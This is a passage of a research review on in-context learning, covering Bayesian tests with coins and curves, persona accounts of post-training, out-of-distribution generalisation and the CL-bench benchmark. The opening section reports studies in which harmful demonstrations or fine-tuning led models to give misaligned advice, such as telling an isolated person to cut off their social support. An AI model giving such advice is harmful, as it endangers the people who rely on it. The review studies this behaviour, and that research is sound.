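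Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether merely reading bad advice is enough to make a model give misaligned answers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. The rate of misaligned answers was about 30 percentage points higher when the advice was presented as demonstrations of the assistant's answers than when the same words were presented as documents, which kept the rate below 1%. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support, but after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community.

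The researchers then varied how the prompt presented the same financial advice:

| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

In a separate test, safe advice with a request to continue produced no misaligned answers, so the effect required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

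Author inference predicts the gap between demonstrations and documents, because demonstrations are written in the assistant's voice and documents are not. But there are simpler explanations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce much the same pattern, and Afonin and colleagues describe a conflict between safety training and following the context. The model could also infer the task "give reckless advice on any subject" without representing a writer. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the model's answers alone.

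A simple build-up of evidence also does not explain how the effect varied. With Gemini, it was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened with more, as the model refused more often. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect.

There is better evidence for character-like representations in fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially activating single features in normal models caused as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned, and adjusting them in misaligned models nearly restored normal behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This makes a similar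 explanation plausible for prompts, but Liu and colleagues got a negative result when they tried to steer the in-context effect through the model's internal activity.

### The default writer after post-training

A base model has no single default writer, so the prompt has to indicate one. Post-training gives the model a default character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three open models as they played up to 275 roles. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default assistant was close to the consultant end.

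The researchers then pushed two base models towards the assistant end of this axis. The models' continuations of "My job is to" increasingly described supportive professions, such as therapist. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely from kinds of people that the base model already represents. The post-trained models stayed near the assistant end during conversations about coding, but drifted away from it during conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

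Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a shared default persona influences a model's behaviour in all contexts, and that the effects of fine-tuning spread more widely when it changes this persona. In their experiments, behaviour that a model learned in other contexts could spread further if they first fine-tuned the model in its default context.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that much of an AI assistant's behaviour comes from the character that post-training selects and refines. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They find that, outside the chat format, these models still write much as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a plain-text request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file.

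Another of their tests shows that post-training also changes what the model predicts outside the assistant's own replies. The user's part of a conversation described a coin flip that would decide whether the assistant solved a dice problem or helped to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probabilities.

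Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. They attribute some mistakes that people rarely make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to portray the character. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to test, because human-like behaviour supports it and other behaviour can be attributed to poor portrayal.

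## How closely do the predictions follow Bayes' rule?

Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads 7 times in 10 flips. If every bias was equally likely in advance, the probability of heads on the next flip is

$$\frac{1 + \text{heads}}{2 + \text{flips}}$$

which here is 8/12, or 67%. This is add-one counting with two symbols. The formula uses only the totals, so shuffling the ten flips doesn't change the answer. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every order of the same outcomes is equally probable.

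A Bayesian learner also gains nothing, on average, from its own guesses. Suppose it draws an 11th flip at random from its prediction, adds the result to the record and predicts again. Two times in three it draws heads, and the prediction rises to 9/13. Otherwise the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{9}{13} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{8}{13} = \frac{2}{3}$$

which is where it started. This is the martingale property. If the prediction instead rose to 75% after an invented head and fell to 60% after an invented tail, the average would be 70%, so the learner would have become surer of heads without seeing another flip.

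The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any predictor treating an endless sequence as exchangeable behaves like a Bayesian learner estimating a hidden source of independent draws. Every such predictor has the martingale property, so a model without it can't be a learner of this kind.

### Drift in a model's own continuations

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) imagine a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company running the trial asks a language model to invent results for the other 50, then uses all 100 to decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as it invents results, the decision depends partly on changes that no real patient data supports.

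The researchers tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4 on simpler data. When given 50 flips of a biased coin, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner as they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. Drifting out of that range was more common when they generated 100 more. Most models failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, even with short continuations, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records written in words.

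Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The long continuations are weak evidence for this, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at some point in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers note this themselves and therefore relied mainly on short continuations.

Many sequences of "coin flips" in text are made up, and people who make them up tend to switch between heads and tails too often. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for such writers would expect the order of flips to matter, so it would fail the coin test too. The failures therefore rule out Bayesian inference about a fixed coin, but not Bayesian inference with a broader prior.

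### Biased priors and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. Every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling base models how often the coin landed heads made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Including the results of actual flips in the prompt had far more effect. Three flips clearly improved the predictions, though even 100 did not remove the error completely.

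The researchers then changed the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. The models adapted faster than the simple formula does, so the researchers added a discount factor $\gamma$. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the running counts of heads and tails. At each flip, both counts shrink before the new result goes in:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}]$$

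The brackets equal 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise, and the predicted probability of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\gamma = 1$, earlier flips keep their full weight. With a smaller $\gamma$, a single tail after a long run of heads lowers the predicted probability of heads to $\gamma$. The best fit for the Llama-3.1-8B base model was 0.88, so its prediction would fall to 88%. The best fit for the instruction-tuned version was 0.47, so its prediction would fall to 47%, making tails more likely than heads. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula would still give heads a probability of 96% after 50 heads and one tail.

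Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updates. That is hard to reconcile with a discount factor of 0.47, which gives a model an effective memory of about two flips. Some discounting was sensible because the coin changed during the test, but two flips are too few to estimate a bias well. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the factor, lowering it in Llama and Gemma-2-2B and raising it in Mistral-7B.

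In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used coins whose bias didn't change. They showed seven models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 flips one at a time in a conversation. The predictions generally moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Small models also gave noticeably different predictions when all the flips came in one prompt, so part of their error comes from the conversational format.

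### The same prediction with different evidence behind it

One head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a prediction of 50%. After one more head, the prediction rises to 60% in the first case but only 51% in the second. Testing only the current prediction would miss this difference.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore measured how many new flips a model's existing estimate is worth. They gave the model earlier evidence, added 16 new flips, and compared how much the old and new evidence influenced its answer. If the two have equal influence, the old evidence is worth 16 flips. For an ideal learner, 64 earlier flips are worth 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists them one by one or gives only the totals.

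Under Bayes' rule, 64 earlier flips should influence a prediction as much as 64 new ones, whether they are listed or summarized. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights, a list of 64 flips had as much influence as 20 to 53 new flips, and a summary of the same flips had as much as 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the totals were first written into the context in a reasoning step, the list and the summary each had as much influence as 58 to 67 new flips, and the answer followed the written totals even when they were wrong.

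The study also found that whether examples outweigh instructions depends on how the question is asked. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next flip, it followed a list of 64 flips fairly closely and almost ignored a stated rate. But when the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips, the three smallest models followed stated rates much more closely than lists.

### What order sensitivity costs

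Few-shot predictions often change when the examples are reordered, whereas an exact Bayesian learner of exchangeable data would make the same predictions in any order. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference matters less than it seems, because the resulting loss of prediction accuracy can be small.

Suppose the ideal probability of heads is 60%, and a model gives 50% with the examples in one order and 70% in another. Averaged over the two orders, the model is exactly right. Either order alone costs about 0.03 bits of extra loss per prediction. In general, if $b$ is the ideal prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction for order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders, then

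$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, q_g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

where $J$ is the cost of using one order instead of the average, and is never negative. In the example, $J$ accounts for the whole loss.

This equation holds for any predictor, even a very bad one, so the evidence that language models are Bayesian on average has to come from measurements. For coin-like sequences of 4 to 256 symbols, the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were within about 0.015 bits of a Bayesian reference. With four possible symbols, the gap shrank from 0.12 bits after four examples to 0.005 after 256. The researchers mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the predictions to avoid zero probabilities. Raw frequencies matched the model's predictions much less well after a few examples, because they give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Add-one counting matched them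 about as well as the reference did, but it is itself a Bayesian rule.

The effect of order varies by task. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, averaging over 16 orders reduced Qwen's loss by only 0.002 nats and did not reliably change its accuracy. On questions with retrieved evidence passages, averaging reduced loss by 0.10 nats for Qwen but only 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are averages, and order can matter far more for individual prompts, as it did in Liu's experiment with cats and dogs.

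Much of the sensitivity comes from the way transformers encode position. The sensitivity disappeared when Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without any position information. This solution wouldn't work for a language model, which needs information about word order.

### Diminishing returns from more examples

A learner can make good predictions and still waste examples. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measure the waste with a performance ratio:

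$$R(r) = \frac{\text{examples the transformer needs to reach error } r}{\text{examples the best method needs to reach error } r}$$

A ratio of 1 means the transformer learns as efficiently as possible. The tasks were noisy curves, each a sum of sines and cosines with up to ten frequencies. The best method averages the predictions for each possible number of frequencies, weighted by that number's posterior probability. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style transformer for each of nine combinations of signal and noise, using prompts of 50 examples, and tested them on prompts of up to 100.

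To reach modest accuracy, which took about 19 examples on average, a transformer needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the best method. This ratio rose to about 1.2 for more demanding targets and 1.45 for the most demanding. At a ratio of 1.45, a transformer would need 87 examples if the best method needed 60.

Splitting the error into posterior variance and Bayes gap, as Wakayama and Suzuki do, helps to explain this. The variance shrinks as examples accumulate, but the gap levelled off after a few examples. Suppose the variance is $1/n$ after $n$ examples and the gap stays at 0.005. To reach an error of 0.1, the ideal learner needs 10 examples and the transformer 11. To reach 0.01, the ideal learner needs 100 and the transformer 200. The transformer cannot reach an error below 0.005 with any number of examples.

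Joo and Klabjan call this inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but their proof assumes that the gap never falls below some fixed level, which is most of what they would need to show. In their experiments, larger models and longer training prompts reduced the gap, but adding more examples still didn't shrink it. The theoretical guarantees don't rule this out, because they apply to ideal predictors, which have no such leftover error.

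### Reading a prior from predictions

All of these tests compare a model with a prior that the researchers chose. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) try to work out the model's own prior in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They use Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A setting called the kernel determines how similar the outputs are at nearby inputs, so some kernels favour smooth curves and others jagged ones.

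In one study, researchers gave Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 points from an unknown function and asked for the value at a new input. The models' errors generally approached those of a Gaussian process with the right kernel, and were well below those of a method that copies the value of the nearest known point. The researchers then estimated the models' inductive bias by finding which Gaussian process kernel made their answers most probable. Of those tested, this was the most jagged kernel for functions of one input and the smoothest for functions of three or four.

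The one-input result has a serious problem because the method favors kernels that make less certain predictions. Suppose a smooth kernel predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a jagged one predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 1. An answer of 5.3 is almost nine times as probable under the jagged kernel, although both have the same best guess. Akata and colleagues found that even the predictions of a smooth Gaussian process looked jagged by this measure. After they corrected for this, smoother kernels did better in some cases, but the models still seemed to expect functions that vary over short distances.

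The effect of post-training is clearer. The researchers trained the 8-billion-weight model further on smooth functions of one input, the kind that had matched its predictions worst by this measure. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made its answers more probable under smooth kernels and brought its errors on new functions closer to those of the Gaussian process. On jagged functions, reinforcement learning also improved the fit, but supervised fine-tuning tended to make the answers less probable, a sign of overfitting to smooth functions.

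### Weighing evidence and choosing what to look at

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) study how players use evidence separately from how they search for it. In the game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Each red light multiplies a button's odds of being the biased one by 1.8, and each green light divides them by 5. In some rounds, certain buttons are unavailable.

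An optimal player wins 67.8% of games. Fifty people won about 61%, roughly the same share as the best models. To find where each player lost games, the researchers calculated how often that player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence they collected.

| Player | Games lost through poor choice of buttons | Games lost through poor conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5% | 5.8% |
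| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1% | 2.9% |

In the eight models tested with both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and those from poor button choices by only 3.0. The researchers also fitted a memory setting that works much like the discount factor for coins, except that it can favour either early or recent evidence. More reasoning moved this setting closer to weighting all rounds equally.

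Researchers examined the internal activity of one model, gpt-oss-20b, during a game in which the evidence first favoured one button and later another. With high reasoning effort, the activity shifted towards the second button shortly after the evidence did, but with low effort it stayed near the first. This is a correlation from one game, so it doesn't show that the activity determined the model's choice.

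### Computing a posterior, or acting as if

People who call in-context learning Bayesian may mean that the model computes a posterior, that its predictions look as if it did, or only that Bayes' rule is a useful standard for judging those predictions. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

The strongest evidence from inside a model that it computes a posterior comes from Chlon and colleagues. Using a linear readout of Qwen2.5-7B's activity, they recovered the number of heads and the length of the sequence almost perfectly. Patching the relevant part of this activity from one prompt into another reproduced more than 85% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts, so the model uses this information. But the formula for the coin turns counts directly into a prediction, without representing a probability for each possible bias, so the result fits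 a counting rule as well as it fits a posterior.

A film-rating test in *BayesBench* is harder to reconcile with the idea that models compute a posterior. Models saw 50 ratings by an unknown user, identified which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted one more rating. If a model computed a posterior over types and averaged its predictions over it, better identification should lead to better predictions. From the Llama model with 3 billion weights to the one with 70 billion, the distance from the ideal answer about the type fell from 0.61 to 0.45, but the distance from the ideal rating prediction rose from 0.28 to 0.53. Some gap is expected because the models had less information than the ideal predictor, but that doesn't explain why the gap in rating predictions was wider for the larger model.

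Models can compute posteriors when they write out their work. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented proteins to classify from a series of measurements. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. When the posterior had a formula, modern reasoning models computed it exactly, and when it had none, they used code to approximate it closely. This is good evidence that current systems can apply Bayes' rule, but we can infer little from it about what happens in a single pass through the network.

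In some settings, models predict approximately as if they had computed a posterior. The match is good for transformers trained on regression and for pretrained models that continue simple random sequences. It is worse when the prompt is long, when the evidence is given as a summary, or when the question is about something the model has to infer as an intermediate step.

Bayes' rule works best as a standard for measuring how well a model learns, because it puts numbers on the shortfalls, such as 0.03 bits lost to the order of the examples or 45% more examples needed. But the comparison requires a stated prior, since the regression models that departed from the memorising predictor looked non-Bayesian under one prior and close to ideal under another. Researchers can choose and report the prior in experiments with coins and curves, but nobody knows what prior the training text implies for an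 ordinary prompt, so there is often no single Bayesian answer to compare the model with.

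## What happens when a task lies outside the training distribution?

Critics often say that language models only interpolate. The claim can mean three different things, each of which implies a different limit.

The strict claim that a model handles only inputs that lie between its training inputs is wrong. Under that claim, a model that learned a curve from inputs between 0 and 1 would fail at 5. An input with hundreds of dimensions almost always lies outside the region that the training inputs enclose, yet models handle many new inputs well. A looser claim, that new inputs have to resemble the training inputs, is more plausible.

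A model may also average the predictions of the tasks it has stored, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. This average always lies within the range of the individual predictions. For example, a model that has stored only the slopes 1 and 2 can't give the right answers for a slope of 3, however many examples the prompt contains. Regression models trained on enough different tasks don't have this limit, because they estimate slopes they have never seen.

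Finally, it can mean that a model only recombines known parts, as in Hahn and Goyal's theory. Such a model can still do new tasks, such as matching people with the capitals of their birth countries. But it cannot do a task that requires an operation, or a way of combining operations, that it hasn't learned.

A failed test alone doesn't show that a model has reached one of these limits. The model may have the abilities it needs but not use them, or the scoring may hide partial success.

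### Choosing between families of functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on about a billion prompts each. Each prompt listed noise-free input-output pairs from one function, and the functions came from four families:

| Family | Functions |
|---|---|
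| Dense linear | Weighted sums of all 20 inputs |
| Sparse linear | Weighted sums of 2 of the 20 inputs |
| Neural networks | Random two-layer networks with 100 hidden units |
| Sinusoids | Cosine waves of one input, with random height and frequency |

Some models were trained on a single family of functions, and others on one of three mixtures: dense and sparse functions, dense functions and networks, or one-input linear functions and sinusoids.

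The mixed models lost almost no accuracy from having to choose the right family. With 16 examples in the prompt, a model trained on equal shares of dense and sparse functions was about as accurate on each family as a specialist trained on that family alone. The specialists, at that point, were close to the best standard methods in accuracy. The mixed models and the specialists had nearly the same error across different numbers of examples, and the small gaps closed quickly as the number grew. The specialists did poorly on each other's functions, even though both families are linear.

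The researchers then tested functions from neither family. When 3 to 7 of the 20 inputs mattered, the mixed model's predictions fell between those of the two specialists. This blend must come from the network's own approximation, even though it resembles posterior averaging. The data had no noise, so three examples are enough to rule out every function of two inputs, and an exact Bayesian predictor would therefore have put all its weight on the dense family.

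To find out whether models can blend families more generally, Yadlowsky and colleagues added a linear function $\ell$ to a sinusoid $s$:

$$f(x) = a\,\ell(x) + (1-a)\,s(x)$$

When $a$ was close to 0 or 1, one family nearly fitted the examples and the predictions were reasonable. For values in between, the model trained on both families made erratic predictions that the examples did not support. It had learned both parts but not how to add them, because every training prompt came from one family or the other. Hahn and Goyal's models did handle new combinations, but their training text combined operations in many ways, so models seem to need training on recombination itself.

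Models also failed on functions that were in the training distribution but extremely rare. The sinusoids had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Models performed well at moderately rare frequencies and failed at the extremes. An ideal predictor could identify even the extreme frequencies from enough examples, because they are within the support of the training distribution. However, learning them would have barely lowered the network's training loss. The theoretical guarantees require a nonzero prior, but having one doesn't ensure that a trained network will behave like the ideal predictor.

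### Retrieval that looks like learning

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained separate GPT-2-style models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each model on the other families. With enough examples, a model's error approached that of a function from its own training family fitted to those examples by gradient descent.

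Suppose a model has learned only straight lines through zero, and the prompt contains (1, 1) and (2, 4) from the curve $y = x^2$. The best-fitting slope is 9/5, or 1.8, so the model would predict 5.4 for an input of 3, but the right answer is 9. More examples would improve the fit of the line but never produce a curve. The linear and quadratic models also reproduced a known quirk of linear fitting, in which the error jumps when the number of examples equals the number of inputs.

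Language models can classify text with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this without learning a new mapping, by finding an example similar to the query and copying its label. They built an artificial version of the task in which a hidden linear rule sorted the inputs into classes and each sequence used different labels for the classes. Of three models, only the one trained with the widest range of labels did well on labels it had never seen.

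The researchers then replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one. All three models failed, even though the right label nearly always appeared in the prompt. Training on more labels made no difference. Copying a label helps only if the model can tell which examples are similar in the relevant way. This result matches Gao and Gao's circuit, which could attach new labels to familiar classes but could not learn a class based on parity.

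One test gave Llama-3-8B examples of a random linear rule that assigned each word to one of ten labels based on the model's own vector for that word. The model scored close to the 10% expected from guessing, but did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten pairs, which let it copy the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on such random rules learned to solve them, so the task is learnable. But that training also supplied a suitable prior, whereas nothing in ordinary text would favor labels that depend on a random combination of thousands of numbers. Llama's low score is therefore good evidence that its training didn't include this kind of task, but weak evidence about whether it can learn new mappings in general.

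### Partial overlap between training and test tasks

Most new tasks are neither identical to the training tasks nor unrelated to them. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive how the error of a simplified attention layer depends on the degree of overlap. Their setting is in-context linear regression with $d$ coefficients per task. The training tasks vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and so do the test tasks. If the two sets share the same main directions, a simple measure of their mismatch is

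$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\text{variance of test tasks in direction } i}{\text{variance of training tasks in direction } i}$$

In an example where the training tasks vary in two directions, the strong direction has a variance of 1.8 and the weak one has a variance of 0.2. Test tasks with the same variances give a mismatch of 1. If the test tasks vary only in the strong direction, with a variance of 2, the mismatch is 0.56. If they vary only in the weak direction, again with a variance of 2, it is 5. The mismatch would be infinite if the training variance were zero in a direction where the test tasks vary, so it is a graded version of the requirement that the task have a nonzero prior.

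The full measure also accounts for the length of the prompt, the noise and the limited number of training tasks. Its rank correlation with a two-layer transformer's errors on different test distributions was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple measure and 0.39 for a standard index of similarity between matrices.

The theory predicts that adding training tasks can increase the error if the test tasks vary mainly in directions where the training tasks hardly vary, presumably because the model learns more precisely which directions it can neglect. It also predicts that when there are few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions can work better than drawing them from the test distribution, because the model then learns those directions well instead of learning all of them badly. The number of training tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will generalise unless one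 also knows which tasks it will face.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause failure even when the rule is familiar. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse one softmax attention layer that trains on $K$ input vectors at right angles to each other. To answer a query, the layer has to find the examples with the same input and copy their output. When each input is equally common in the prompt, the share of attention on the right examples is

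$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + \sum_{j} e^{\beta_j}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the match score between the query and an identical input, and the $\beta_j$ are its scores with the $K-1$ other inputs. If the test inputs are at right angles to all the training inputs, every score is zero and the share is $1/K$. With ten inputs, only 10% of the attention goes to the right examples, and the prediction is no better than a random guess. Overlap alone does not prevent this. A test vector that points in the average direction of the training vectors also gets scores of zero, because the layer has learned only to tell the training vectors apart.

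### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Near-perfect prediction on familiar data doesn't show which assumptions will shape a model's predictions on a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of those assumptions, called an inductive bias probe. It starts with a proposed "world model", a set of underlying states that determine the data. The researchers then adapt the model separately to many small datasets whose outputs depend only on those states. If the model's predictions are based on the same states, they should match for inputs that share a state and usually differ for inputs that don't. The main experiments used fine-tuning, so they test the bias left by pretraining, not learning from a prompt.

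For the orbital-mechanics test, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The model predicted planets' positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Under Newton's laws, a solar system's state consists of its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets of simple functions of this state, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

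They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true state recovered the correct law every time.

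That comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the sequences contained little information about the planet's mass, which appears in the law and which the comparison model received directly. But this doesn't explain why the formulas also lacked the inverse-square dependence on distance.

The researchers found a similar gap with the board game Othello. Models trained on games nearly always predicted legal moves, but when adapted to new tasks they tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. On a measure of how well models distinguish such boards, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and an untrained one 0.84. Predicting legal moves doesn't always require information about the whole board, and the models seem to have learned little beyond what the predictions required.

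*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbital failure came from the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

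Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training contexts so that small errors would not build up. With a long context, their transformer learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler did. When they restricted attention to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. The reason is that, over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

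$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The last two positions supply everything except the acceleration $a_t$, which depends on the force.

This shows that transformers can learn the law, but the researchers already knew the law and chose restrictions that suited it. They also used simpler data, with one planet and a fixed sun. Vafa and colleagues' main conclusion still holds because several internal solutions can predict the same orbits equally well, and the training loss alone does not determine which one a network learns.

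### Structure that the model represents but doesn't use

In the orbital test, the model had not learned the structure it needed, but a language model can also fail when its internal activity already contains that structure. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and wrote out a random walk, in which each word is followed by one of its neighbours. As the walk continued, the models' vectors for neighbouring words moved closer together until they formed a rough map of the grid. The researchers also arranged words in a line.

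In the first test, four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights had to give any valid next word. They did so reliably when the walk was the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply, even though their internal maps were just as good.

The second test added about ten examples of a rule such as "go two squares down", and then gave the model a new word. The best scores were around 40% on a four-by-four grid. For one-step rules, picking at random from the neighbours seen in the walk would score about 30%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75% right, so they could often learn the rule once they had the grid. The word vectors also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk. The main problem for these open models was that they used the context poorly.

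Models that reason at length did better on some layouts. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models had some success with lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt gave them the grid. They often but not always identified a grid of the right size when asked to describe the structure behind a walk. Hints about the layout also improved their results. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a reasonable prior, since a long list of unrelated words gives little reason to look for a grid.

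### New knowledge in a long prompt

Word grids are very different from ordinary work. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from realistic documents, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product or a set of experimental data. Experts wrote 500 of these contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens each, and 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented the material, altered existing facts or chose obscure sources so that models could not rely on their training.

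The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the context, a model solved less than 1%. The models did worst on tasks that required finding patterns in data or working within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

A task has 16.6 requirements on average and counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. If a model met each requirement independently 90% of the time, it would solve about 17% of tasks ($0.9^{16.6} \approx 0.17$). A rate of 91.7% would give 23.7%. Real errors are not independent, so these are not estimates of the models' true rates, but a model can score low even when its answers are mostly correct. *ContextGuard* (2026) similarly notes that a model may follow the main line of reasoning and still fail because of a few scattered requirements.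 Strict scoring also lowers the score models get without the context, so that score is weaker evidence than it seems that they knew nothing relevant.

The requirements seem mostly fair. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 of them and traced 95.5% to the task or the context. Only 70, or 0.4%, could not be derived from either, although one such requirement is enough to make a task impossible. Grading adds some uncertainty, because GPT-5.1 judged all the answers. People who checked 100 answers found its judgments more than 90% accurate, but even a few per cent of wrong judgments matter when the average score is 17.2%.

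Strict scoring does not explain all the failures. Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 overlooked relevant information in 55.3% of its failed answers and misapplied information in 61.5%. It made formatting errors in 35.3%, and many answers had more than one problem. Few of these tasks seem to be absent from the training data, as a line plus a sinusoid was for Yadlowsky and colleagues' models. An invented legal code contains new facts, but training data includes many legal codes and examples of people applying them. Models probably fail mainly because they miss or misapply information in long contexts. Tasks that require inferring a general law from data may come closer to the limits found in the function experiments.

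Training can reduce this weakness somewhat. In *Context-CoT* (2026), training on worked reasoning based on supplied documents raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 9.06% to 12.85%, while training on answers alone helped very little. By contrast, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* found that twelve existing methods gave only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt.

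Later published scores are only slightly higher. Wizwand's *CL-Bench* page, which tracks benchmark results, lists a best score of about 26%. A companion test, CL-bench Life, uses everyday messages, fragmented notes and activity records, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 22.2% of the companion test's tasks and that twelve models averaged 14.5%. Because the companion test has different material and requirements, its scores can't be used to judge whether newer models do better on the original test.

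## Why does the frequency of text affect tasks that have exact answers?

A model can fail at a task it can otherwise do because the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. A shift cipher, for example, encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, and decoding moves it back. With a shift of 13, "come" becomes "pbzr". Each encoded message has only one correct decoding, however common its wording. McCoy, Yao and colleagues reported in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary English sentences but only 13% of sentences with altered and shuffled words.

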